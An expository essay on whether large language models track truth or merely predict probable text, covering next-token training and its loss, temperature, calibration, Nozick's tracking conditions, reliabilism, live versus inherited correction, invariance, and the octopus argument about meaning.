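# Whether large language models track truth or only predict probable text, and when the two diverge

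## What a language model predicts, and what "probable" means

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it on a huge body of text, the corpus, by adjusting its parameters (internal numbers, usually billions of them) until the text that actually follows each passage gets a high probability. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, yet models trained this way often answer factual questions correctly. Whether such a model tracks truth or only predicts probable text depends in part on what its probabilities refer to.

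### Tokens, sampling and temperature

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with 1.63 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, roughly four times the size of comparable vocabularies at the time. Given any text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and together form the next-token distribution. After "Q: What is the capital of Australia?" a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability and gives Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane, Darwin and Perth lower ones.

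To write more than one token, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole string $y$ of $n$ tokens after a question $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature changes the proportions beforehand. The network's raw output is a score $s_i$ for each token, and at temperature $T$ the probability of token $i$ is

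$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ the distribution stays as training left it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% there. At $T=0.5$ they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T=2$ about 47%, 33% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero the likeliest token wins every time. Keskar and colleagues thought sampling a poor way to answer factual questions, since a user who samples will now and then get Sydney from a model that ranks Canberra first. (That is good advice as long as the top-ranked token does begin the right answer. It need not, as an example below shows.)

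### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes its training as density estimation, which means approximating an unknown probability distribution from samples. A base model makes an awkward assistant because it may respond to a quiz question with an answer or with four more quiz questions, since either can follow a quiz question in written text.

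Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into one people can talk to. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes its usual steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same loss as before on different text. They then typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scores can come from human ratings, and more recent methods use reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

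Each response receives its own reward, so a model maximises reward by putting all the probability on the best-scoring response, however common or rare that response was in any text. In practice, developers limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier distribution.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that prediction teaches the model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. It is unclear how long this account will hold, because the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Anthropic's short companion to the essay, *persona selection model*, forecasts more growth. "It only predicts the next token" describes the training of a base model well, but only partly describes the training of the products people use.

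### What the training loss rewards

At each position in the corpus, the training procedure takes the probability $q$ that the model gave to the token that really came next and computes $-\log q$. This is the log-loss, and its average over the corpus is the cross-entropy. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives some values using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.01 when the right token has a probability of 0.99, 0.67 at 0.51, 0.71 at 0.49, and 4.6 at 0.01. The loss is therefore almost the same whether the right token comes narrowly first or narrowly second, but it is very large when the model is confident in the wrong one.

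What distribution makes the average as small as possible? Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, sets the problem up by grouping together all the places where the same context occurs. His example is "She is excellent at her role as a", which different writers continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Let $\pi_c$ be the share of training positions that have context $c$, let $f_c(w)$ be the fraction of those positions where token $w$ follows, and let $q_c(w)$ be the model's probability for $w$. The cross-entropy is

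$$L(q) = -\sum_c \pi_c \sum_w f_c(w)\log q_c(w).$$

Adding and subtracting $\log f_c(w)$ splits this in two:

$$L(q) = -\sum_c \pi_c \sum_w f_c(w)\log f_c(w) \;+\; \sum_c \pi_c \sum_w f_c(w)\log\frac{f_c(w)}{q_c(w)}.$$

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the text. It does not contain $q$, so training does not change it. The sum after the plus sign is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It cannot be negative, because $\log x \le x-1$ implies that for each context $c$, $\sum_w f_c(w)\log\frac{q_c(w)}{f_c(w)} \le \sum_w \left(q_c(w)-f_c(w)\right) \le 0$, where the sums run over the tokens that occur after $c$. The divergence is zero only when $q_c(w) = f_c(w)$ for every context and token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for each token equals the frequency with which that token follows that context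 in the training text.

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, use calculus to get the same result for models that recommend products, and they describe the best predictor as a histogram of what came next. Early language models were literally histograms. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994) describes estimating the probability that one word follows another by dividing the number of times the pair occurs by the number of times the first word occurs.

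If a context occurs ten times in the training data, followed seven times by "yes" and three times by "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. This is the lowest possible loss. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 99% it is 1.39. The minimum stays at 70% even if "yes" is the true answer and the three writers who said "no" were mistaken, because the loss doesn't depend on which answer is true.

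All this assumes unlimited data and unlimited capacity, and no real model has either. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) prove that with unlimited text, the unique best predictor is the true conditional distribution, but they say nobody can hope to reach it in practice. Kalai and colleagues add that a perfect match would require a prohibitive amount of training data. A model's size also limits how much it can match. According to *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024), a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can exactly match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most $k/(\omega-1)$ contexts. For CTRL, which was trained on 140 gigabytes of text, that limit is about 6,500 contexts.

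A real model has to use the same parameters for a great many contexts, so it is not a table of frequencies. Most questions people type never occurred word for word in the corpus, and the model's probabilities for them come from regularities that lowered the loss on similar text. The theorem describes what training pushes towards, but not which regularities a finite model learns. Much of the disagreement about truth and prediction is about those regularities.

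### Three meanings of "probable"

When someone calls an answer probable, they may mean that it is common in the corpus, that the model is likely to produce it, or that it is likely to be true. Corpus frequency is how often writers give that answer in similar contexts. String probability is the probability the model assigns to one exact wording, calculated with the product formula above. The probability that a claim is true given the evidence is a different kind of quantity that depends on documents, measurements and arguments, and on how reliable they are.

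Corpus frequency and truth come apart even when nobody is mistaken, because people do not write down the obvious. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom bother to say that a banana is yellow. Their other example involves real error. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that sampled answers in those proportions would assert a flat Earth in one conversation out of ten, and the person reading it would see no trace of the other nine. (A corpus is not even a fair survey, since some people write far more than others.)

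String probability differs from corpus frequency because one answer has many wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 which country in North America has the most people. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigned "USA" the higher probability. When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. The probability of the correct answer was split among "United States" and all its other wordings, and the rare "U.S. of A." got very little of it.

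An invented case shows all of this with numbers. Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus answer the question of who designed the Harrow Bridge. Of these, 550 name the engineer, Edith Marlow, and 450 name the contractor, Tom Reed, whose name is on the plaque. The signed drawings survive, and someone who weighed them along with everything else would be 98% sure that it was Marlow. A base model that matches the corpus perfectly has this distribution over complete replies:

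| Reply | Probability | Person named |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom Reed" | 45% | Reed |
| "Edith Marlow" | 22% | Marlow |
| "Marlow" | 15% | Marlow |
| "It was Edith Marlow" | 10% | Marlow |
| "E. J. Marlow" | 8% | Marlow |

For the answer "Marlow", the corpus frequency is 55%, the most likely single wording has a probability of 22%, and the probability given the evidence is 98%. The most likely string overall is "Tom Reed", which is wrong. If each reply starts with a different token and that token determines the rest, the output names Marlow 55% of the time at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ that falls to about 30%, and near zero the output is always "Tom Reed". The usual advice to lower the temperature for factual questions therefore makes a wrong answer more likely here, even though the right answer is more common in the corpus.

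The remedy is to add up the wordings before comparing:

$$P(\text{answer } a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ that means } a} P(y \mid x).$$

From here on, "the most probable answer" means the answer whose different wordings have the largest total probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimate this total in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many replies and having another language model reduce each to a short answer, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count together. Some replies are harder to group, and Wagner and Abend ask where one such as "probably heads" should go.

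In multiple-choice tests the splitting does not always matter. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the splitting cannot change which option the model picks as long as the probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With "Edith Marlow" and "Tom Reed" as the options, the outside strings hold 33% and the gap is only 23%, and the splitting does change the pick. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for wording by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in. On the science quiz OpenBookQA, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% with no further training. Some of that gain may come from correcting other biases towards common phrases, but a low score on such a test can understate how much probability a model gives to the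 right answer.

### The same question in different contexts

A language model minimizes its loss by matching how often each continuation follows a given context, and the context includes every sign of what kind of document this is. In a history textbook, the answer to "Who built the pyramids?" is Egyptian labourers. In a novel, it depends on the plot, and on a conspiracy forum it may well be aliens. A model that gave the textbook answer in all three places would have a higher loss than one that adapted its answer to the document.

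When the text gives no sign of its source, the best prediction averages over the possible kinds of source, weighted by how often each contains the question. Suppose 70% of the occurrences are in reference works that are right 99% of the time, 10% are in novels that are right half the time, and 20% are on forums that are right a quarter of the time. The correct answer then gets a probability of 0.693 + 0.05 + 0.05, or about 79%. The model would give it 99% if the page looked like a reference work.

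Keskar and colleagues built CTRL to show this. They labeled each training text with its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror, Reviews or the forum r/conspiracy, and then gave the trained model the same opening under different labels. After "Anarchism is", the Wikipedia label led to an encyclopedic definition ("a political philosophy that advocates the abolition of all forms of hierarchy"), and the Books label led to "the only true and practical form of Socialism". After "A knife", the Horror label led to a description of a stabbing, and the Reviews label led to a four-star review of a kitchen knife.

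Those samples were hand-picked. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of web addresses on accuracy in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with each document's web address in front of it, except during the last tenth of training, then asked it the same commonsense questions under different addresses. It got 60.9% right under the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, 53.6% under boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. On three other tests, the gap between the two sites was 4 to 5 points. A line of text with no bearing on the facts therefore changed accuracy by several points, though most answers did not depend on it. In a related test, where each task got a made-up address to suit it, the scores of a model trained without addresses hardly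 changed.

Sometimes the correct answer depends on the missing context. The answer to "When does the school year start?" differs between the United States and Australia, but Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, argue that models tend to give the globally dominant answer, September, even where they have probably memorised the local one. They measured how often a model preferred the right answer for both of two countries as the stated country changed. A model with 3 billion parameters did so on 21.4% of the question pairs, and on 24.1% when its training text included place labels, so small models, at least, can make little use of context even when they are given it.

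Phrasing something as a question changes the context. Wagner and Abend compare the bare opening "The keys to the cabinet" with a request to name the word most likely to follow it. After the opening alone, "is" and "are" should each get a probability that matches how often writers use them there. After the request, "are" should get nearly all the probability, because anyone trying to answer correctly would name the more common word every time.

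### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability are correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 500 with 90% probability and 500 with 60%. If it gets 450 of the first group and 300 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated but still makes 250 mistakes. A model that put 75% on every answer and got 750 right would also be calibrated, but it would be much less useful because users couldn't tell from the probabilities which answers were more likely to be right.

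Minimising cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that gives its answers a probability of 70% when only 60% are right. Lowering those probabilities to 60% would reduce the loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 per question, if there are two possible answers), and training should find such an easy improvement. They find that base models are well calibrated on quiz questions and post-trained models less so. However, the loss calibrates a model to the text. In the Harrow Bridge case, a probability of 55% for Marlow is exactly right as a forecast of what the next writer will put, but far too low as a judgement about the bridge.

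When a model has been post-trained to respond well, the probability it gives a token can differ from the chance that its answer is right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the task is to guess the next toss, the best policy is always to guess heads. A model following that policy produces the token "heads" with 100% probability, but its guess is right only 60% of the time. Wagner and Abend conclude that such a model's token probabilities should not count as its confidence at all, and that users should instead ask it to state a probability in words. They concede that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated.

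The claim that a language model "only predicts probable text" combines three separate questions. The first is what the training objective rewards. For a base model, it rewards matching how often each continuation follows a given context in the corpus; for a post-trained model, the answer depends on who or what scores the outputs. The second is what the model represents internally. A network could hold information about which claims are true and still give probability to false ones, because people write them. The third is what the model outputs, which also depends on context, wording, temperature and post-training.

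## What it means to track the truth

A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because a colder room would have produced a lower reading. An answer tracks the truth in the same way if different facts would have led to a different answer. Counting correct answers cannot settle whether they track the truth, because the count does not show what the answers would have been if the facts had been different.

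Imagine a program that screens people for a disease that 1% of them have. It prints "healthy, 99% sure" every time. The program is accurate, since it is right 99% of the time, and perfectly calibrated, since its stated probability equals its success rate. But it doesn't track anyone's health, because it prints the same thing whether or not the person is sick.

Honesty is also different from tracking the truth. An honest person says what she believes, so someone who trusts a broken clock can honestly give the wrong time. Meaning is different too, because even a false sentence has to mean something.

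### Nozick's conditions

The phrase "tracks the truth" belongs to a definition of knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981. In the abridged reprint, *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), a person knows a claim $p$ when four conditions hold:

1. $p$ is true.
2. The person believes $p$.
3. If $p$ were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If $p$ were true, the person would believe it.

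Philosophers now call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. A true belief that meets both tracks the truth.

Adherence requires that the person would believe $p$ in slightly different circumstances in which $p$ is still true. Conditions 1 and 2 cover only the actual circumstances, in which $p$ is true and the person believes it. Nozick borrows a case from Gilbert Harman in which someone kills a dictator, the newspapers report it in their first edition, and all the media then falsely deny it. One man reads the first edition and happens to miss every denial. His belief is true, but he would have given it up if he had heard the denials, so it fails adherence.

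"If $p$ were not true" refers only to the situations most like the real one. To test whether I know there is a tree in my garden, I imagine a garden where nobody planted one. A world in which scientists feed false experiences to my brain is too different from the real one to count.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but the conditions carry over if "gives the answer $p$" replaces "believes $p$". Since a model that samples may give an answer only some of the time, a difference between probabilities is a convenient measure:

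$$D = P(\text{answers } p \text{ if } p \text{ is true}) - P(\text{answers } p \text{ if } p \text{ is false}).$$

The screening program has $D=0$. In the invented Harrow Bridge case, the model names the real designer, Marlow, 55% of the time. Suppose if Reed had designed the bridge, only 50 of the 1,000 passages would have named Marlow. Then $D = 0.55 - 0.05 = 0.5$. The model's answers depend quite strongly on who designed the bridge, even though a sampled answer is wrong nearly half the time.

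### Three clocks, and two rival accounts

Williams (2018), in *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock*, tests these conditions on someone who wakes from a nap at exactly 4:30, looks at a clock that has always worked, and sees that it shows 4:30. In one version, the clock is working normally. In another, a fleck of dust stopped it exactly 24 hours earlier. In a third, a cult that considers the hour after four o'clock cursed has built the clock to run backwards during that hour. At four o'clock the hands jumped to five, and they have been moving back since, so they show the right time only at 4:30.

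If the sleeper with the stopped clock had woken at 4:31, she would still have believed it was 4:30. Her belief is therefore insensitive, which fits the common judgement that she doesn't know the time. With the backward clock, she would have believed at 4:31 that it was 4:29, not 4:30, so her actual belief is sensitive. It also meets adherence. Yet she is just as lucky to be right as she was with the stopped clock. Williams concludes that knowledge can't be defined purely in terms of what would have happened.

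The main rival to sensitivity is safety, which turns the conditional round: in nearby situations where the person believes $p$, $p$ is true. The two are not equivalent. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the versions of its main defenders. Ernest Sosa's version covers only the claim in question. Duncan Pritchard tolerates a few errors in less similar situations, and his extended version also covers other claims that the person might have reached by the same method. Some of Timothy Williamson's formulations include neighbouring claims as well. The clocks show how much this matters:

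| Condition | Normal clock | Stopped clock | Backward clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Safety, for the same claim only | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Safety, for neighbouring claims too | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The backward clock fails only when neighbouring claims count, because someone who looks at it at 4:31 forms a false belief about a different time. Similarly, when the correct answer changes, a language model has to switch to the new correct answer, not just to a different one. A single question is therefore a poor test of tracking, and a batch of similar questions with different correct answers is a much better one.

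Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem with George, who knows he has hands. If a demon had taken his hands and were deceiving him, George would still believe that no demon was deceiving him. A sensitivity requirement therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon, which sounds absurd. This is a good objection to defining knowledge by sensitivity, but a much weaker one to using sensitivity to test whether a model's answers vary with the facts, because no one needs a chatbot to rule out such far-fetched scenarios.

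Reliabilism takes a different approach. In its simplest form, it counts a true belief as knowledge if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. But it is hard to decide what the process is, because the same event can be described in several ways. Reading a clock is usually reliable, but if the clock stopped yesterday afternoon, the same glance is also an instance of reading a stopped clock, which is unreliable. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, by Conee and Feldman, made this objection famous. It applies to every benchmark score, because "answering questions", "answering questions about medieval treaties" and "answering this question at temperature 1" can all describe the same event and may have very different success rates.

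*Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the problem that a process's reliability can change over time. Its example is weather forecasting, which has improved. A language model that isn't updated gets worse at questions about current affairs as the world changes.

### From the world to the answer

A language model trained only on text has no direct contact with things like the Moon or a bridge, so its answers can depend on the facts only indirectly. The world affects what writers believe, writers produce text, that text shapes the model, and the model produces an answer.

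Indirectness alone does not prevent tracking. As *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classrooms, by trusting a chain of transmission that guarantees nothing. What matters is how much dependence survives each step. Take a claim that each link passes on as either "yes" or "no". Suppose a link outputs "yes" with probability $a$ after receiving a "yes" and with probability $b$ after receiving a "no". If the chance of receiving a "yes" is $x$, the chance of passing one on is

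$$xa + (1-x)b = b + x(a-b).$$

A change in $x$ therefore comes out multiplied by $a-b$, which is that link's own value of $D$. If each link responds only to the one before it, the value for the whole chain is the product:

$$D_{\text{chain}} = D_{\text{writers}} \times D_{\text{text}} \times D_{\text{model}} \times D_{\text{answer}}.$$

If the values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, their product is about 0.62. If any value is zero, the product is zero, so a better model can't recover a fact that no writer could have found out.

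Each link in this chain can break. Writers may lack the evidence, or they may all share a misconception. They may also know the truth and not put it in the text, because they are lying (like the newspapers that deny the dictator's death), writing fiction or leaving out the obvious. The model may not learn a fact from the text because the text appeared too late to be used in training, or because the fact came up too rarely. And a model that has learned the right information may still output something else because of the context, the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature or its post-training.

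### Four test cases

**A fact that changed after training ended.** Suppose a company replaces its chief executive a month after a model's training text ends. Without a search tool, the model names the previous one, because its training text doesn't include the change. The model is in much the same position with companies that kept their chief executives. Its answers about them are right, but they would have been the same if those people had resigned last week. The model may therefore track who held the post when its training text ended without tracking who holds it now. Whether its answer is safe to rely on depends on how easily the fact could have changed, so it is much safer to ask an old model for a country's capital than for an exchange rate.

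**An invented citation that happens to exist.** A user asks for a source on an obscure topic. The model has no particular paper to draw on, so it combines a plausible surname, year and title. By luck, that paper exists, so the citation is accurate. But the citation fails sensitivity, because the same patterns would have produced it if nobody had written the paper. It passes a safety test limited to this claim, since the paper would still exist if circumstances were slightly different. It fails if the test also covers similar claims, because most other references the model makes up this way will be fictional. If a model instead produced the same citation because it occurred in a hundred bibliographies, the citation would depend on the paper's existence.

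Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. In the most similar situation where that is false, perhaps because a technical fault delayed the launch, newspapers, mission logs and schoolbooks would have given a later date, and so would a model trained on them. The model also gives the same answer when the question changes slightly, so it meets the adherence condition. Training rewarded the model only for matching what people wrote, but what they wrote depended on when the landing happened. A text predictor can therefore track a fact if the frequencies in its training text track that fact.

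Sensitivity depends on what someone would believe if a claim were false, but 17 × 24 could not have been anything other than 408. Nozick accepted that the condition cannot apply to necessary truths. A causal test doesn't help much either, since it is hard to see how a multiplication fact could cause anything. Safety is too easy to satisfy here, because even a lucky guess that 17 × 24 is 408 could not have been false.

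Pritchard's extension gives a usable test, which is to check other claims reached by the same method. A model that can multiply will answer 442 for 17 × 26, while one that memorised only this one product may fail. The result can also depend on how wide a range of problems is checked. Lopez-Paz's essay cites work on transformers (the usual type of network behind language models) in which a model that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly may fail with four digits. Such a model may have memorised the sums, or learned a rule that works only up to the length it was trained on.

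### Inherited and live correction

The Moon landing and new chief executive examples differ in whether the relevant corrections happened before or after training. That difference is central to the account in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026). The paper uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, for any pattern of support that lets us expect outputs to be right across a range of cases. Its main term is "answerability". An output is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws.

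A model can inherit some answerability to the facts from the people who wrote its training text. They measured things, checked records and corrected one another, and training can preserve the effects. Training on human writing does not guarantee this, however. Propagandists revise their work for years to suit an audience or a party line, and a model trained on that work inherits those revisions instead.

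Live answerability requires that new mismatches between a model's output and the world can currently affect that output, for example through a search result, a sensor reading or an error message from a program the model has just run. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the sentence comes from a calibrated laboratory test, a sample with a different amount of lead would have produced a different number. A model working from text alone might write the same sentence because such numbers are usual in lab reports. Its sentence would mean the same thing and could also be true, but it wouldn't depend on the sample.

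A system with a live route to the facts may still be unable to correct itself. Reynolds calls this ability corrective control and lists five requirements for it. Changes in the facts must reach the system. The system must be able to register a mismatch. The check must not repeat the error it is meant to catch. The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response, and the response must improve the output in time. If a monitor correctly reports that a thermometer has drifted but the staff ignore every alert, the last requirement is not met. A search tool with an out-of-date index fails the first requirement, although from the outside it looks like a working route to the facts.

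Whether a model tracks the truth therefore depends on what it is connected to. A network with fixed parameters can track today's exchange rate with a search tool but not without one. Reynolds assigns these properties to what he calls the arrangement, meaning the model together with the prompts, records, tools and human reviewers that can affect a particular task. He excludes information that cannot reach an output, because if the arrangement included all of science, every chatbot would get credit for checks that never affect its answers.

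Correction is also limited in time. A user who corrects a chatbot may improve the rest of that conversation, but the model's parameters stay the same, so it repeats the error to the next user unless some stored memory carries the correction over. A proof checker used in training corrects the model only during training.

On this view, settling whether a model's words have meaning would not settle whether its errors can be corrected. In one thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate people by listening in on their undersea cable. The thought experiment's inventors argue that the octopus doesn't understand the messages. Some philosophers instead imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and argue that his words do refer to things. Reynolds takes no side, but he says that in both cases an error that never shows up in the text cannot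 be corrected.

The account makes predictions that could fail. In a proposed medical test, a search tool should help with questions that guidelines answer, and a measuring instrument should help with questions about a patient's present condition. If search alone helped equally with both, that would be evidence against the distinction between routes. Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory, on which systems do better when they have more relevant information, predicts the same pattern. He proposes a harder test, in which his scheme must predict performance on new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does. So far he has tried the analysis only on simulated data, which he says cannot establish the claim. The difference between inherited and live correction doesn't depend on the results of these tests, because a fixed model with no outside input cannot respond to later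 events. It is still unknown whether all five requirements help predict performance.

### Likelihood and invariance

Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is the wrong test of truth because it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Unlikely things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery or being diagnosed with a rare disease, and a lie becomes highly probable if it is repeated a million times in the training corpus.

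The claim that likelihood is not sufficient is hard to dispute, but the lottery example is weaker than it looks because it confuses the chance of an event with the probability of a sentence that reports it. Any given ticket holder had a tiny chance of winning, but once newspapers have printed the winner's name, a model trained on them can give that name a high probability after "The winner was". A better example is a true event that nobody has written about, or a patient whose rare illness looks like a common one in the description the model receives.

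Lopez-Paz proposes replacing likelihood with invariance, an idea he takes from Nozick's later book *Invariances* (2001). Nozick calls a fact objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations, meaning all relevant changes of viewpoint or circumstances. In relativity theory, for example, the length of a moving object depends on who measures it, but a certain combination of distance and time is the same for every observer, so that combination has a better claim to be objective. Nozick says invariance explains why people can reach an objective fact from different angles, why they can agree on it, and why it holds whatever anyone believes.

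Lopez-Paz applies this to a corpus in which somebody has repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" many times. A model trained on it will tend to answer "Berlin", which is correct by the standard of maximum likelihood. A person would want the radio, friends, newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers to agree on the answer. If the biggest source said Berlin and all the others said Paris, it would be sensible to conclude that the biggest source was wrong. "Paris" is the common answer in ordinary text because Paris is the capital, but how often text names a city does not determine whether it is the capital.

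On a tracking account, agreement among sources is good evidence if each source would have said something different had the facts been different. If they all copied one encyclopedia, their agreement adds very little to the evidence from the encyclopedia itself. The strength of the evidence in the Paris example therefore depends largely on whether the sources are independent, and counting the sources that agree does not measure that.

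Somebody also has to decide which transformations are admissible. "Christmas falls in summer" is true in Australia and false in England. If a change of country is admissible, the sentence fails the test, but the fuller claim "In Australia, Christmas falls in summer" passes. Nozick answered that scientists discover facts and admissible transformations together, revising each in light of the other. The philosopher Federica Russo, whom Lopez-Paz quotes on choosing environments in social science, says there is no "golden recipe", which, if true, leaves engineers without a procedure.

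In 2019 Lopez-Paz and others turned the idea of invariance into a training method called invariant risk minimization, which leaves the choice of environments to its users. Given training data from several environments $e$, such as different hospitals, it looks for a representation $\phi$ of the input for which one predictor $w$ is the best possible in all of them at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{for every } e,$$

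where $R^e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. A small example shows the aim. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and let $X_2$ be an effect of $Y$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } e^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$, whatever $e$ is. The best prediction from both variables gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(e^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, so the weights change with the environment. At $e=3$ they are 0.1 and 0.9, and the mean squared error is 0.9, compared with 9 for $X_1$ alone. Ordinary training would therefore use both variables. But with the same weights at $e=0.5$, the error is about 0.81, compared with 0.25 for $X_1$ alone. The rule that fitted the training data far better does worse in the new environment because it relied on a relationship that didn't hold there.

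Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was only limited evidence that the method beat ordinary training in practice, and one of the three papers he cites for this is his own. He gives two reasons: the optimisation problem is so hard that people use approximations, and a simple label such as "cow" contains almost no information about how a classifier reached it.

Lopez-Paz hopes language models can do better, because they can write out their reasoning. He suggests asking a model the same question from several perspectives, such as those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist, and keeping only what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer. He presents this as a sketch and reports no trial of it. The method could expose an answer that depends on the question's framing. But all three specialists are the same network trained on the same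 text, so their agreement doesn't protect against a mistake that runs through the whole corpus. Lopez-Paz acknowledges this and adds that catching such mistakes would take other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments.

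## The argument that a text predictor cannot track truth

Some critics think the way developers train a language model rules out any real connection between its answers and the facts. They disagree about what exactly is missing, but most of their arguments share four steps:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
2. The goal of the training settles what the system does.
3. A system can predict text without regard to truth.
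4. So when a language model gives a correct answer, the correctness is a by-product.

Even if all four are right, concluding that a text predictor *cannot* track truth also requires assuming that by-products don't depend on the facts. Tree rings are a counterexample. In dry regions, trees grow wider rings in wet years, so different weather would have left different rings, even though trees don't grow in order to record the weather.

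### Meaning, belief, indifference, fiction and propositions

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

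The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. But when a bear chases A, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. The octopus receives only $e$, so they conclude that no amount of listening will teach it the relation.

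This is an argument about meaning, and Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true. Suppose B once told A that four people live on B's island. If A asks again, the octopus can answer "four", and it would have answered "five" if B had counted five people and said so. Its answer therefore tracks the population. The octopus can't tell A whether it is raining on B's island today, because it no longer gets news from the island. A human impostor with perfect English who had cut the cable couldn't either, for the same reason.

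Bender and Koller also thought that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep impersonating a person, since people always have new things to say. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and about many situations that no one has written about before. Training on text has produced something more flexible than a list of memorised replies, whether or not these chatbots understand what they write.

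The computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a similar argument about belief. He argues that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, rather than who walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation, just as "the Shire" is for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model performs the same operation in both cases, even though the difference between history and fantasy matters to the reader.

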